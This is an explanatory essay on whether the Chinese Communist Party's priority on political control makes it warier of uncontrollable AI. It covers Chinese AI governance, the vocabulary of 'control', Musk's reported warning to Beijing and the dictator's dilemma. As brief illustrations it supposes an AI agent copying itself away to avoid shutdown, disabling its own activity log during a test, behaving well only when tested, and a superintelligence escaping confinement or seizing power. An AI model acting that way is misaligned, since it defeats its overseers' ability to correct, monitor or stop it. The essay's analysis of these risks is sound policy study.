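# Does the Chinese Communist Party's priority on control make it warier of uncontrollable AI?

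## What "control" means in this question

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has ruled the People's Republic of China since 1949 and allows no organised rival. It supervises the press, the internet, the courts, large companies and its own officials. It also oversees an artificial intelligence industry second only to that of the United States. Commentators in China and abroad disagree about whether the party's focus on control makes it more careful with AI. Some expect it to fear an AI system that nobody can control, and so to be cautious. Others expect it to take risks or miss warnings, because it works in secret, punishes people who report bad news and does not answer to voters.

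Much of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use "control" to mean several different things. *Political control* is the Party's power over information, organisations, companies and officials. *Regime security* is the Party's continued hold on power, which Chinese documents call political security. Political control is the main means by which the Party pursues regime security, and officials apply the idea of security broadly. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues), a China Media Project study of how Chinese AI spreads official narratives, describes a "comprehensive national security concept" that covers culture, the environment and, most recently, AI. *Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it.

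### Who governs AI in China

The Politburo, roughly two dozen senior officials led by the Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, sets political direction. About every six weeks its members hold a study session on a single subject, where an outside expert lectures and Xi gives a speech. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) says these sessions may signal what senior leaders consider important. On 25 April 2025 the subject was AI, for the first time since October 2018. According to the summary by Xinhua, the official news agency, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called for breakthroughs in chips and basic software, wide practical use of AI, and systems to monitor its risks and respond to emergencies. On 3 June leaders of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) met to turn those directives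 into concrete plans, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's New National System*.

Ministries and agencies write nearly all the binding rules. The policy analyst Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to this bureaucracy, gives the leading role to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and public AI services. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across government. MIIT handles industrial uses and much of the technical work behind the rules. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, helps test for cyber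 vulnerabilities. The state newspaper Global Times describes the ministry's remit as counter-espionage and political security in *China's security agency issues warning to social media copycats*. These bodies work without a single AI law and issue separate measures for separate technologies, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains.

Local governments and companies build the AI. In 2023, Shanghai's city government opened Mosu Space, which gives start-ups free data and office space and cheaper computing power. Beijing and Shanghai each back an AI investment fund of 10 billion yuan, about 1.4 billion dollars, and a national fund holds 60 billion yuan. Colville and colleagues also trace state money to several of the leading model developers. In research covered by Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven*, Xuechen Chen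 and Lu Xu argue that firms such as ByteDance and DeepSeek in turn help to shape the safeguards on their own products.

"The Party fears" is therefore shorthand for the views of particular people with different jobs. An official who polices online speech and one who must deliver economic growth can have different worries about the same model. The balance between them has also shifted. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, alarm at the gap with the United States led the leadership to rethink how tightly to control technology companies, and that it then apparently gave the NDRC its coordinating role. That role has never been public, and he cautions that outsiders can see little of the rivalries inside the system.

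### Loss of control

The Chinese term for "loss of control" is *shikong* (失控), which also describes a skidding car or a crowd that turns violent. Li Qiang, a military-law scholar (not China's premier), wrote the entry on it for *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. He found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. According to *Part I* (2025), the glossary project grew out of an unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution in Munich in February 2025, where the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and compared their definitions of nine.

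Li derived his definition from a passage in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a government text that two bodies under the CAC published in 2025. The passage describes AI that might one day gather outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. Under Li's definition, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

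The "or" makes this definition broad. It counts a translation program that garbles a contract as a loss of control, because the program has failed to do what its users intended, even though any of them can switch it off. If both conditions had to hold, the garbled contract would be an ordinary fault, and loss of control would cover only cases in which a system goes wrong and people cannot correct it. Those are the cases people have in mind when they speak of uncontrollable AI.

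Tsinghua CISS also lists under *shikong* the risk, taken from the same government framework, that extremists could get knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from a poorly managed model. The authorities would then have lost control of dangerous knowledge, even though the model did what its user asked. When a Chinese official warns of *shikong*, a reader has to look at the surrounding sentences to learn whether the danger is an AI that people can't control or extremists using one that follows their instructions.

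Li suggests that two tests from international law could apply to AI systems by analogy. Courts use them to decide whether a state controls an armed group abroad. "Overall control" exists when the state finances, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. A company that built an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers or networks) and set it to work would have overall control of it, but might lack effective control over one step the agent took overnight.

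Scholars outside China also lack an agreed term. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that existing definitions differ considerably in scope and in the period they cover. They instead proposed three grades based on how severe and lasting the failure is: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

### Three meanings of "controllable"

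A second word, *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), causes more confusion because Chinese officials use it so often. It can mean that a system operates predictably and stays under human direction. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, used it that way when he wrote that the new framework should keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and guard against runaway risks to human survival, China Daily reported.

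*Kekong* can also mean obedient to the Party's rules. The same framework includes "safety guardrails", which are filters on a model's inputs and outputs meant to keep generated content controllable, compliant and safe. Some of what these filters block, such as leaks of personal data, would worry regulators in any country. But the CAC also vets public chatbots for political content, and there "controllable" means that the model will not embarrass the Party.

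"Control" can also mean freedom from foreign dependence. Chinese media once called a group of American firms with a deep presence in China's networks the "eight guardian warriors", and security-minded officials wanted to replace their systems with "secure and controllable" ones. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance heightened this concern, according to Graham Webster, a scholar of Chinese technology policy who took part in talks between the two countries. By 2017, many foreign companies and governments suspected that "secure and controllable" was a way to shut them out of the Chinese market, as The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017) describes. Brookings' *China as a cyber great power* notes that Xi has argued for adopting foreign technology only where it is "controllable".

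At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi called for a base of AI software and hardware that the translation of Xinhua's summary describes as "autonomously controllable". The Chinese phrase is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "self-reliant and controllable", and in the same sentence Xi speaks of mastering high-end microchips and basic software. He was asking for a supply chain that no foreign government can cut, but English readers who know about autonomous AI will probably think he meant machines that people can rein in when they act on their own. Later in the speech he called for the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", alongside early warning and emergency response. There *kekong* most likely concerns how AI behaves, though it is unclear from the speech whether good behaviour means obeying the operator or the Party.

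*Zizhu* by itself is also an unreliable guide. In Xi's phrase it describes China acting independently, but in the framework's passage on AI that escapes human control, it describes a system that acquires outside resources on its own.

Context does not always show which meaning of "controllable" an official intends. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, said that AI must develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable manner", in the words of China Daily (2025). His session was on the legal governance of cyberspace, where predictable operation and obedience to Party rules would both have been natural topics. Officials also combine the meanings. In September 2025 Wang Lihong of the CAC urged less reliance on imported chips and software frameworks while outlining how to strengthen security governance for AI, according to MLex's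 *China calls for independence in AI chips, frameworks amid US curbs* (2025). A Chinese standard for generative AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers both how a chatbot should answer questions about China's political system and whether the supply of its underlying hardware is secure. How often officials say "controllable" is therefore very little evidence of whether they fear loss of control.

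### Fear of misuse and fear of escape

The vocabulary of control covers two distinct fears. One is that people will use AI against the Party. For example, a forger abroad might release a convincing video in which Xi announces his resignation, and it might spread for a few hours before censors catch it. The software would have worked as intended, and a person would have chosen the target. The authorities could respond in familiar ways, by deleting the video, punishing those who share it, and requiring makers of such software to label its output.

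The MSS has described this kind of danger publicly. In July 2025 it warned that hostile foreign forces had used deepfakes, realistic fabricated footage, to mislead the Chinese public, stir panic and undermine stability, though it gave no example involving a leader. The warning, reported in Global Times' *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (2025), also named biased algorithms, leaked user data and foreign-run accounts that inflame quarrels over gender and labour. In each case the MSS was worried about what an enemy could do with the technology.

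The other fear is that AI will escape everyone's control. Suppose a company schedules the AI agent managing its servers for shutdown, and the agent copies itself to a machine the company cannot reach and keeps running. No enemy has given it orders, and neither the company, the CAC nor the forger with his video can stop it. Testing before release, reliable ways to shut systems down, and limits on what an agent can access would help, but deleting posts or arresting people would not.

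Some cases fall between the two. A chatbot that makes a forbidden remark about a leader has acted against its maker's intentions, which looks like a minor loss of control. But the maker can take it offline within minutes, and the remark itself is what alarms the regulator. Such an episode might still teach officials that AI systems don't reliably do what their makers intend, which could make them warier of more serious failures. Whether it has done so is an empirical question.

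The distinction between the fears also doesn't depend on whose interests a leader wants to protect. An AI that seized power from humanity would take it from the Party as well, so a general secretary could fear AI's escape purely out of concern for regime security. That would still count as fear of escape, whereas a fear of leaked jokes about him would not, even if he sincerely called it a fear of uncontrollable AI.

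### Warier than whom?

"Warier" needs a comparison, and there are three candidates. The title question is about cause. It asks whether the Party is warier of uncontrollable AI than it would be if it ruled the same country, with the same rivals and the same chips, but cared less about control. Nobody can run that experiment, so observers can only compare periods, agencies or technologies and see whether caution rises and falls with concern for control. In Sheehan's account of the period after ChatGPT, leaders who had cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 eased off when they saw how far ahead the Americans were. They still cared about political control, so their caution can change a great deal for other reasons, in this case the fear of falling behind.

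Comparing the Party with *the US government* is easier, since both publish rules and make speeches, but it is poor evidence of what causes any difference in caution. The two governments differ in their laws, access to advanced chips and distance from the technical frontier, and any of these could explain a difference that an observer might attribute to the Party's priority on control.

Another question is whether the Party is as wary as *the danger warrants*. The answer depends on how dangerous AI is, and experts disagree about that. A government could be more careful than Washington, and more careful than it would have been under other rulers, and still do far too little. This comparison matters most to anyone who wants to know whether the Party would stop a dangerous project in time.

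In all three comparisons, wariness can refer to what the Party wants, what its leaders believe or what its officials do, and these can differ. A leader may be determined never to lose power but not believe that software could take it from him. Or he may believe it and press on because he expects a rival to build such software first. Officials may also take useful precautions without having the danger in mind. The CAC set up compulsory registration and pre-release testing of AI models mainly to keep them from upsetting its controls on online content. Sheehan reports that over roughly the past two years the CAC and its subordinate bodies have widened their attention to other risks, and a standards committee under the CAC is now drafting technical standards from a list of dangers that includes loss of human control. Tests that officials designed for political speech may one day help to catch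 a system that resists shutdown, but that would not mean that the people who wrote the first rules were worried about one.

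## The argument that a party intent on control would fear AI it cannot control

The argument that the Party would be wary of uncontrollable AI infers what its leaders will do from what they want. The Party has spent decades making sure that no company, army or church can challenge it, so it should be less willing than any other government to let an AI do so. A newspaper editor, the head of a car company and a physicist have all made this argument in public. Its supporters most often cite a conversation in Beijing that only one participant has described.

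### From a newspaper column to a meeting in Beijing

Craig Addison, a Hong Kong news editor, made an early version of this argument in a South China Morning Post column, *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*. The column probably dates from 2018, because it says that a chatbot a Chinese platform took down in 2017 was removed "last year". Addison argued that winning the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be a hollow victory for a party that tolerates no dissent. As a sign of the Party's temperament, he pointed to its censors, who he believed ban supernatural stories from film and television because the stories suggest that there are powers the Party cannot control. He also cited the chatbot, which had told a user that the "Chinese dream", Xi's slogan for national revival, was to live in America.

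The chatbot is a weak example of the danger Addison had in mind, since its operators could switch it off. Addison also thought Beijing had to stay in the race with the Americans, Russians, Israelis and Canadians rather than hold back, even at the risk of releasing something it could not control.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, says he put this argument to Chinese leaders in person. He visited Beijing and Shanghai from 30 May to 1 June 2023 and met the foreign, commerce and industry ministers, the Party secretary of Shanghai and reportedly Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk's quiet, untweeted China trip*. On 5 June he said that he had had productive discussions about AI risks and the need for oversight, and that he understood from them that China would begin to regulate AI. On 12 July,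 in an audio discussion on Twitter with US Representatives Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher, he said he had warned senior leaders that a digital superintelligence could usurp the Party's power, and that he thought the warning had "resonated", according to Butts in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*. Anna Edgerton, who covered the same discussion for Bloomberg, reported him as saying that such a system could try to take over the country. In September he told US senators at a closed meeting that he had raised superintelligence with senior Chinese officials, according to a person in the room cited in Edgerton's *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (2023).

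All of these accounts trace back to Musk. The Korea Times (2023) reported that Tesla released no readout of his meetings. According to the foreign ministry's press release, he opposed separating American and Chinese supply chains. He also had reason to describe his hosts generously, because the Shanghai factory had built more than half of the cars Tesla sold the year before, and he told the two congressmen that he had "some vested interest in China". Officials courting a large foreign investor also had reason to listen politely. His account is decent evidence that someone raised the idea with senior officials, but weak evidence of what they thought of it.

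Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the open letter that Musk signed, later told a more elaborate version of the story. CNBC interviewed him in late 2024 for an article that survives as a Newsio repost, *China's AI balancing act*. He said Musk told the officials that if anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all mental work), the superintelligence would run China rather than the Party. According to Tegmark, the officials had "a very strong reaction", and some of them "really hadn't thought about that". He concluded that Washington had no need to persuade Beijing, because the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist". China's foreign ministry did not immediately comment on the anecdote.

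Tegmark had set out the reasoning a few weeks earlier in an essay, *The Hopium Wars* (2024). The essay criticized the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would race to powerful AI and use its lead to set terms for everyone else. Tegmark called this a suicide race, arguing that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever finished first would lose along with everyone else. When readers asked whether China would really stop, he answered that it was not in the Party's interest to disempower itself by letting a Chinese company build uncontrollable AGI. Just before that, he had made the same point about the United States government in nearly the same words.

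Later reports that AI frightens the Party have mostly been about something other than uncontrollable AI. In December 2025 the Indian newspaper Mint carried a Wall Street Journal story by Woo (2025), *China is worried AI threatens party rule*. It describes a fear that chatbots might lead people to question the Party, and tighter rules on what goes into a model and what comes out. That fear is about people, but a reader who sees only the headline, which would have suited Musk's warning, could easily count the story as support for Tegmark.

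### Did the warning lead to China's first AI rules?

Tegmark told CNBC that China "came out with their first AI regulations" less than a month after Musk's warning. If the timing is right, the anecdote would be strong evidence that officials acted on a fear of superintelligence as soon as someone explained it to them. Tegmark placed the meeting in "early 2023", but Musk's known visit that year was at the end of May. Inside Privacy's *China Takes the Lead on Regulating Novel Technologies* (2022) and Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations* give the dates of most of the rules.

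| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August 2021 | Regulators publish draft rules on recommendation algorithms |
| 1 March 2022 | The algorithm rules take effect |
| 10 January 2023 | Rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, take effect |
| April 2023 | The CAC publishes draft rules on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots |
| 30 May to 1 June 2023 | Musk visits China |
| 6 June 2023 | The State Council, China's cabinet, lists a draft AI law in its plan for the year |
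| 13 July 2023 | The CAC publishes the final rules on generative AI |
| 15 August 2023 | The generative AI rules take effect |

Both parts of the claim are wrong. China began regulating AI with its algorithm rules of 2021 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), almost two years before Musk's trip. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose minister Musk met, helped issue them. Tegmark evidently meant the generative AI rules, which were the first of their kind. But the CAC published the draft the month before Musk arrived and the final version six weeks after he left, so the warning could at most have influenced the revisions in between.

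On 6 June 2023, five days after Musk flew home, the State Council released a legislative plan that included preparing a draft AI law, as reported in Caixin Global's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023). The plan covered the whole government's work for the year, including money laundering, merger declarations and commercial encryption, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023*, so ministers are unlikely to have added the AI law because of a conversation held days earlier. Musk's first account also suggests that the idea did not come from him, since he said Chinese officials had told him about their plans to regulate, according to AFP's *Musk says China detailed plans to regulate AI* (2023). The law has since become less of a priority. By 2025 the State Council's plan no longer listed a draft, as the legal scholar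 Zhang Linghan pointed out in a commentary quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025).

Officials in Beijing had other sources of alarm that week. On the day Musk landed, hundreds of AI scientists and executives published a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The same day, Xi chaired a national security meeting that called for efforts to "safeguard political security" and to improve the security governance of data and AI, according to Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023). The Party's leaders were therefore already treating AI as a matter of security, including political security, before Musk had finished his first day of meetings.

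### The argument step by step

Without the anecdote, the argument still stands as a chain of reasoning:

1. The Party puts its hold on power ahead of its other goals.
2. It suppresses rival centres of power.
3. An AI system that nobody could control would be a rival centre of power.
4. China's leaders see this.
5. They are able to stop Chinese laboratories from building one.
6. They will therefore restrain the laboratories.

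Scholars of Chinese politics give good support to the claim that the Party puts holding power first. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, finds that regime security has been central to Xi's idea of national security since he introduced it in 2014, and that the 2022 congress reaffirmed this. But the Party can pursue this priority in different ways. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in Chinese technology policy, in which leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically weak and reassert ideological control when they feel strong. The Party bases its claim to rule partly on growth, so an official who loosens the rules on AI companies may be just as concerned with keeping the Party in power as one who tightens them.

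The suppression of rivals is equally well documented. Xi set up the Central National Security Commission in 2013 partly to counter domestic threats to the regime and partly to take the security apparatus away from his own rivals, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. The Associated Press reports that China spends more on police and security personnel than on its armed forces, and that the Party had been cracking down on technology companies to reassert its authority over them. The targets in all these cases were people and organisations. No machine has yet been a rival to the Party, so the record can't show whether it would treat one the same way.

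An uncontrollable AI would be such a rival only if it were powerful enough. A runaway agent that copies itself to a few rented servers is a nuisance, closer to a computer virus than to a coup. A system that can outthink the people trying to stop it would be a rival, and Tegmark expects AGI to be that kind of system by default. Several readers of his essay disagreed, and one wrote that decent plans already exist for keeping such systems aligned with their makers' goals. An AGI that stayed obedient would be a very powerful instrument of political control. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* reports that Gallagher told Musk in July 2023 that even if the Party took the warning to heart, it would not slow down enough, and that Xi would use AI to cement "totalitarian control". Party leaders would have to judge in advance whether AGI research was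 more likely to strengthen their control or to produce a system they could not control.

The step of the argument that the Musk and Tegmark accounts support least is that leaders see the danger, and Tegmark's own statements weaken it. If some senior officials "really hadn't thought about that" in the middle of 2023, then decades of attention to political control had not led them to the fear on their own, and Musk had to suggest it. In his replies to readers, Tegmark also conceded that neither American nor Chinese leaders had yet fully understood the payoffs of the race, which he blamed on wishful thinking and a well-funded disinformation campaign. He added that the Chinese leadership seemed, if anything, more concerned than Western leaders about AI as a threat to human existence, but one reader called his evidence for this reasonably weak.

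The state has shown that it can humble large companies, and the draft rules of April 2023 required developers to submit a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, according to The Hindu's *Elon Musk says China will initiate AI regulations* (2023). But a check at launch does not catch a model that misbehaves while its makers are still training or testing it. Some Chinese companies also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and no regulator can recall those. The Party can probably stop any Chinese laboratory it decides to stop, but the argument holds only if it also finds out in time which one to stop.

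### Why fear of losing power need not mean restraint

Even if all of this were true, it would not necessarily lead to restraint. Readers of Tegmark's essay pointed out that the argument leaves out three things a government needs to know when deciding whether to race: how likely AGI is to escape, how bad it would be for a rival to get a controllable AGI first, and whether the rival will race anyway. They were writing mainly about Washington, but one noted that the same applies to Beijing.

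A simple model shows how a priority on power affects the decision to build AGI. Let *p* be the chance that the Party loses power if Chinese laboratories build AGI, and *r* the chance that it loses power if they do not, for example because an American AGI gives the United States the means to bring it down. Let *V* be the value that leaders place on staying in power, and *B* the other benefits of building, such as faster growth. Building is worth (1 − *p*)*V* + *B* to them and abstaining is worth (1 − *r*)*V*, so they will build if *B* is greater than (*p* − *r*)*V*.

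Tegmark's remark about a world without the United States amounts to setting *r* at zero, if no other rival takes its place. Leaders then build only if *B* exceeds *pV*, so the more they care about power, the less likely they are to build. He is right about that world. But if leaders think abstaining is more dangerous than building, caring more about power makes them more likely to build. This happens, for example, if they put the chance of losing power at 10 per cent if they build and 30 per cent if they don't. A strong attachment to power therefore gives more weight to whichever danger leaders already think is greater.

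Tegmark answers that nobody knows how to control AGI, so *p* is close to 1 and building it can't help, whatever the Americans do. This argument works if Chinese leaders share his estimate, but not if they only think the risk is serious, because they could still prefer a serious risk to certain subordination to Washington.

A government could also build a superintelligence but keep it confined. Addison expected the first government to have one to do this for fear of losing control, and thought a totalitarian state more likely to do so than a company such as Google. This may be the argument's best prediction, since the Party usually treats useful but dangerous things this way. He saw two problems. The superintelligence might be clever enough to escape, and if it didn't, confinement would put it at a disadvantage against rivals' systems that were free to act. One of Tegmark's readers added that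 leaders who hear a system is dangerous may want one in a laboratory, partly to learn how much to worry about everyone else's. A frightening warning could therefore speed up the race unless leaders also believed that their own system would escape.

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, doubted the argument for a simpler reason. She told CNBC that people had wrongly predicted the Party would hold back the internet because it threatened Party rule. She expected Beijing to try to dominate AGI while building rules that limit what it may do inside China. The comparison is useful evidence of how the Party treats a technology that is both promising and threatening. It is less useful on loss of control, because the internet endangered the Party through its users, whom officials could watch, block and arrest. Her forecast assumes that rules will also work on AGI, which Tegmark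 denies.

### "No government" wants to be unseated

Musk thought his warning had gone down well, and explained that "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence". That undercuts the argument that the Party in particular would fear such AI. If every government shares the fear, the Party's attachment to control doesn't explain it, and one would expect the same caution in Washington, Paris or Delhi. Tegmark's essay has the same problem, because he expects both superpowers to ban uncontrollable AGI at home out of self-interest, which gives no reason to think either is warier.

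A defender of the argument can reply that the Party has more to lose than other governments and more power to act. An elected president expects to hand power to an opponent within a few years under the same constitution, while the Party has no plan to hand power to anybody. Because it tolerates fewer rivals than a democracy does, one might expect it to notice a new kind of rival earlier and mind it more. It can also intervene more easily, because a company that receives an order from the centre has no independent court in which to fight it and no opposition party to lobby. The same warning might therefore lead to faster action in Beijing than in Washington, even if both governments were equally frightened.

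The point about the party's means of control is persuasive, although it concerns power more than wariness. A government that can halt a laboratory in an afternoon may worry less beforehand because it believes it can always step in later. If an AI system escapes, stepping in later may not work.

The part about motive is more doubtful. An American president and his generals would also fear an AI that could seize the government. Both systems stand to lose everything in a takeover, so the Party has little extra reason to fear one. A difference is more likely over smaller dangers, such as a company whose AI makes it too powerful for officials to manage, or an assistant that millions of people trust more than the state news. The Party would mind these more than most governments would, and a democracy might not see the second as a danger at all. But in both cases the AI may be doing just what its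 owners or users want, so the Party's extra concern is mainly a fear of people rather than of AI itself.

Given this objection, the argument shows only that the Party has at least as much reason as any other government to fear an AI that nobody can control, and that its leaders could act quickly if they came to believe in the danger. It does not show that the Party's priority on control makes it warier of such an AI.

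### The weaker claim that control slows Chinese AI

A different argument, often made alongside this one and easily confused with it, is that the Party's instinct for control slows China's AI industry, whether or not the Party fears superintelligence. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), published by an Australian security think tank, makes this case. It lists over-regulation, ideological conformity and cautious incrementalism as obstacles to Xi's ambitions. It says that national security limits on moving data across borders make compliance hard for foreign companies, and that rules requiring chatbots to reflect "core socialist values" set the industry up for conflict with the censors. It describes the Party's obsession with security as a straitjacket that the Party chooses to wear and can loosen, and notes that the State Council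 had urged officials and courts to be tolerant towards AI.

Events since then have weakened the stronger forms of this claim. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek surprised the world with its models, and in 2026 another, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* presents as further proof of how fast China's frontier capabilities are advancing. Tsinghua CISS is an interested party, and rapid progress does not show that regulation has no effect on the pace, since Chinese laboratories might have moved faster without it. Any slowdown could be due to American limits on chip exports as easily as to censorship. Still, regulation that allows this much progress is not a tight constraint.

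Even if the rules did slow Chinese laboratories, the delay would be a poor substitute for caution about loss of control. Engineers who spend a month teaching a model to avoid forbidden subjects learn little about whether it would resist being switched off. The delay would give everyone somewhat more time to solve the harder problem of keeping AI under control, but it would not require anyone to work on it.

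## The arguments that the same priority leads to risk-taking or blindness

People who expect the Party to handle AI badly mostly accept that its leaders would hate to lose power to a machine, but doubt that they would see the danger in time or fear it more than other threats. Some worry that a government that frightens people into silence may be among the last to learn that something has gone wrong. Others worry that a party determined to hold power would take risks, because it has uses for AI, and reasons to hurry, that a government less concerned with control would not have.

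### What a feared ruler can find out

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma, in which a ruler cannot learn what his subordinates and citizens really think or know because they fear him. They obey but hide their grievances, so he cannot tell who is loyal and who is merely careful. The political scientist Henry Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) gives East Germany before the Berlin Wall fell and Tunisia before the Arab Spring as examples of quiet anger that led to a crisis the regime had not expected.

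In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that AI might turn central control of information, which had handicapped the dictatorships of the twentieth century, into a great advantage. A government could collect everything its subjects said and did, and use machine learning to work out what they wanted.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), an essay in Foreign Affairs, argues that AI can weaken autocrats by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). According to the essay, officials manipulate any figure that affects their careers, and an algorithm trained on those figures will reproduce them. Leaders could then have their own beliefs repeated back to them with the apparent authority of a machine. Farrell later admitted that the essay's boldly stated arguments were claims about what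 was plausible, and that nobody should have staked their life on them.

Better evidence came from Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego. He took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. According to his abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the censorship AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. People who expect punishment avoid dangerous subjects or write about them in code, so the training data contain few examples of what the model is supposed to detect. Yang found that training it on more posts of the same kind hardly helped, but training it on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

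Yang presented a later version as *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, and Carnegie Endowment research from March 2026 also treats the problem as an inherent limit on AI censorship. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* points out that data from democracies can help train the tools of repression, which partly gets around the problem. One of Farrell's readers was reminded of an old joke in which the Soviet Union conquers the world but leaves Finland capitalist to find out what things should cost.

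All of this evidence concerns what citizens think, but engineers would probably be the first to notice an AI system slipping out of control. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company sees an AI agent switch off its own activity log during a test and tells her manager, who has a launch date to meet. Her warning would then have to pass from the manager to the city officials whose fund has invested in the company, from them to a ministry, and from the ministry to the Politburo. If each of the three passes it on with a probability of 80 per cent, it reaches the Politburo only 51 per cent of the time. A large American company has similar layers, but its managers do not usually fear being detained for delivering bad news.

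The Party knows it has this problem and works to reduce it. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read, and set up petition systems so that people can complain without organising. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and some scholars think such reports help the central government discover what local officials would rather hide. Another of Farrell's readers argued that informants and reports from local officials have served the Party well enough since 1949, and that it doesn't much need better data.

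AI failures may also be easier to check than loyalty. A ministry that distrusts a company's report can rerun the test itself, although this would not help with a model that behaves well only during tests. The dictator's dilemma is therefore a good reason to expect Chinese leaders to misjudge public opinion, but a weaker reason to expect them to misjudge an AI system's behaviour. It does not suggest that they would be indifferent to either if they knew the truth.

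### Who would raise the alarm

An essay carried by The Living Library argues that people harmed by an authoritarian state's algorithmic mistakes have no obvious recourse. The state may also be almost unable to see these mistakes, because its own policies have distorted the data it would use to find them. Subordinates are reluctant to correct a leader even when his policies are heading for disaster. The essay suggests that faith in the leader's ideas and faith in the algorithm could reinforce each other.

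Suppose a city's welfare software wrongly labels thousands of families as fraudsters. In a democracy, some of them will sue, a newspaper may investigate, and an opposition politician will see a political advantage in taking up the case. These responses are slow and sometimes fail, but they don't need the government's approval. In China, the families can petition the same authorities that bought the software, and a newspaper can print the story only if the Party tolerates it.

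The same gap would matter if a laboratory hid a near miss with a dangerous system. No opposition party could summon its director to a hearing, and an engineer who took her evidence to a journalist would put herself and the journalist at risk. The leadership would depend on reports from the people most likely to be blamed.

This argument has an advantage over the claim that the Party especially fears a machine takeover. Every government has reason to fear a takeover, but weak outside scrutiny results directly from how the Party keeps political control. If weak scrutiny makes an AI accident more likely, the Party's priority on control is part of the cause.

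Defenders of the Chinese system can reply that it has a different kind of accountability, in which officials answer to those above them. The central leadership can halt a laboratory at once, and it can dismiss or jail an official whose negligence embarrasses it. This works well once the leadership knows about a problem, but the threat of severe punishment also gives officials a reason to hide problems from it.

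Critics can also overstate what scrutiny does outside China. Courts and newspapers are best at exposing harm that has already happened to people who can complain about it, and an AI system that is close to escaping has not yet hurt anyone. American companies keep secrets too. When Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, researchers around the world can study them and publish what they find without Beijing's permission. This gives the Party an outside check that it did not design, although it covers only finished models, not problems that arose during development.

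These points are general, and the Party's record of accidents and cover-ups with other technologies is better evidence of how much the lack of scrutiny matters.

### AI as an instrument of rule

The Party also buys AI to help it govern. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja and other economists, is the most thorough study of these purchases. It examines whether local police buy more facial-recognition software after unrest, whether the software then prevents unrest, and whether the companies that sell it become more innovative.

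The researchers took their record of unrest from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for sales by 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police forces and other security bodies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

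The economists compared each prefecture, the level of government below a province, with itself over time. Local security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest rose. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies) raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, which suggests that the agencies were reacting to it.

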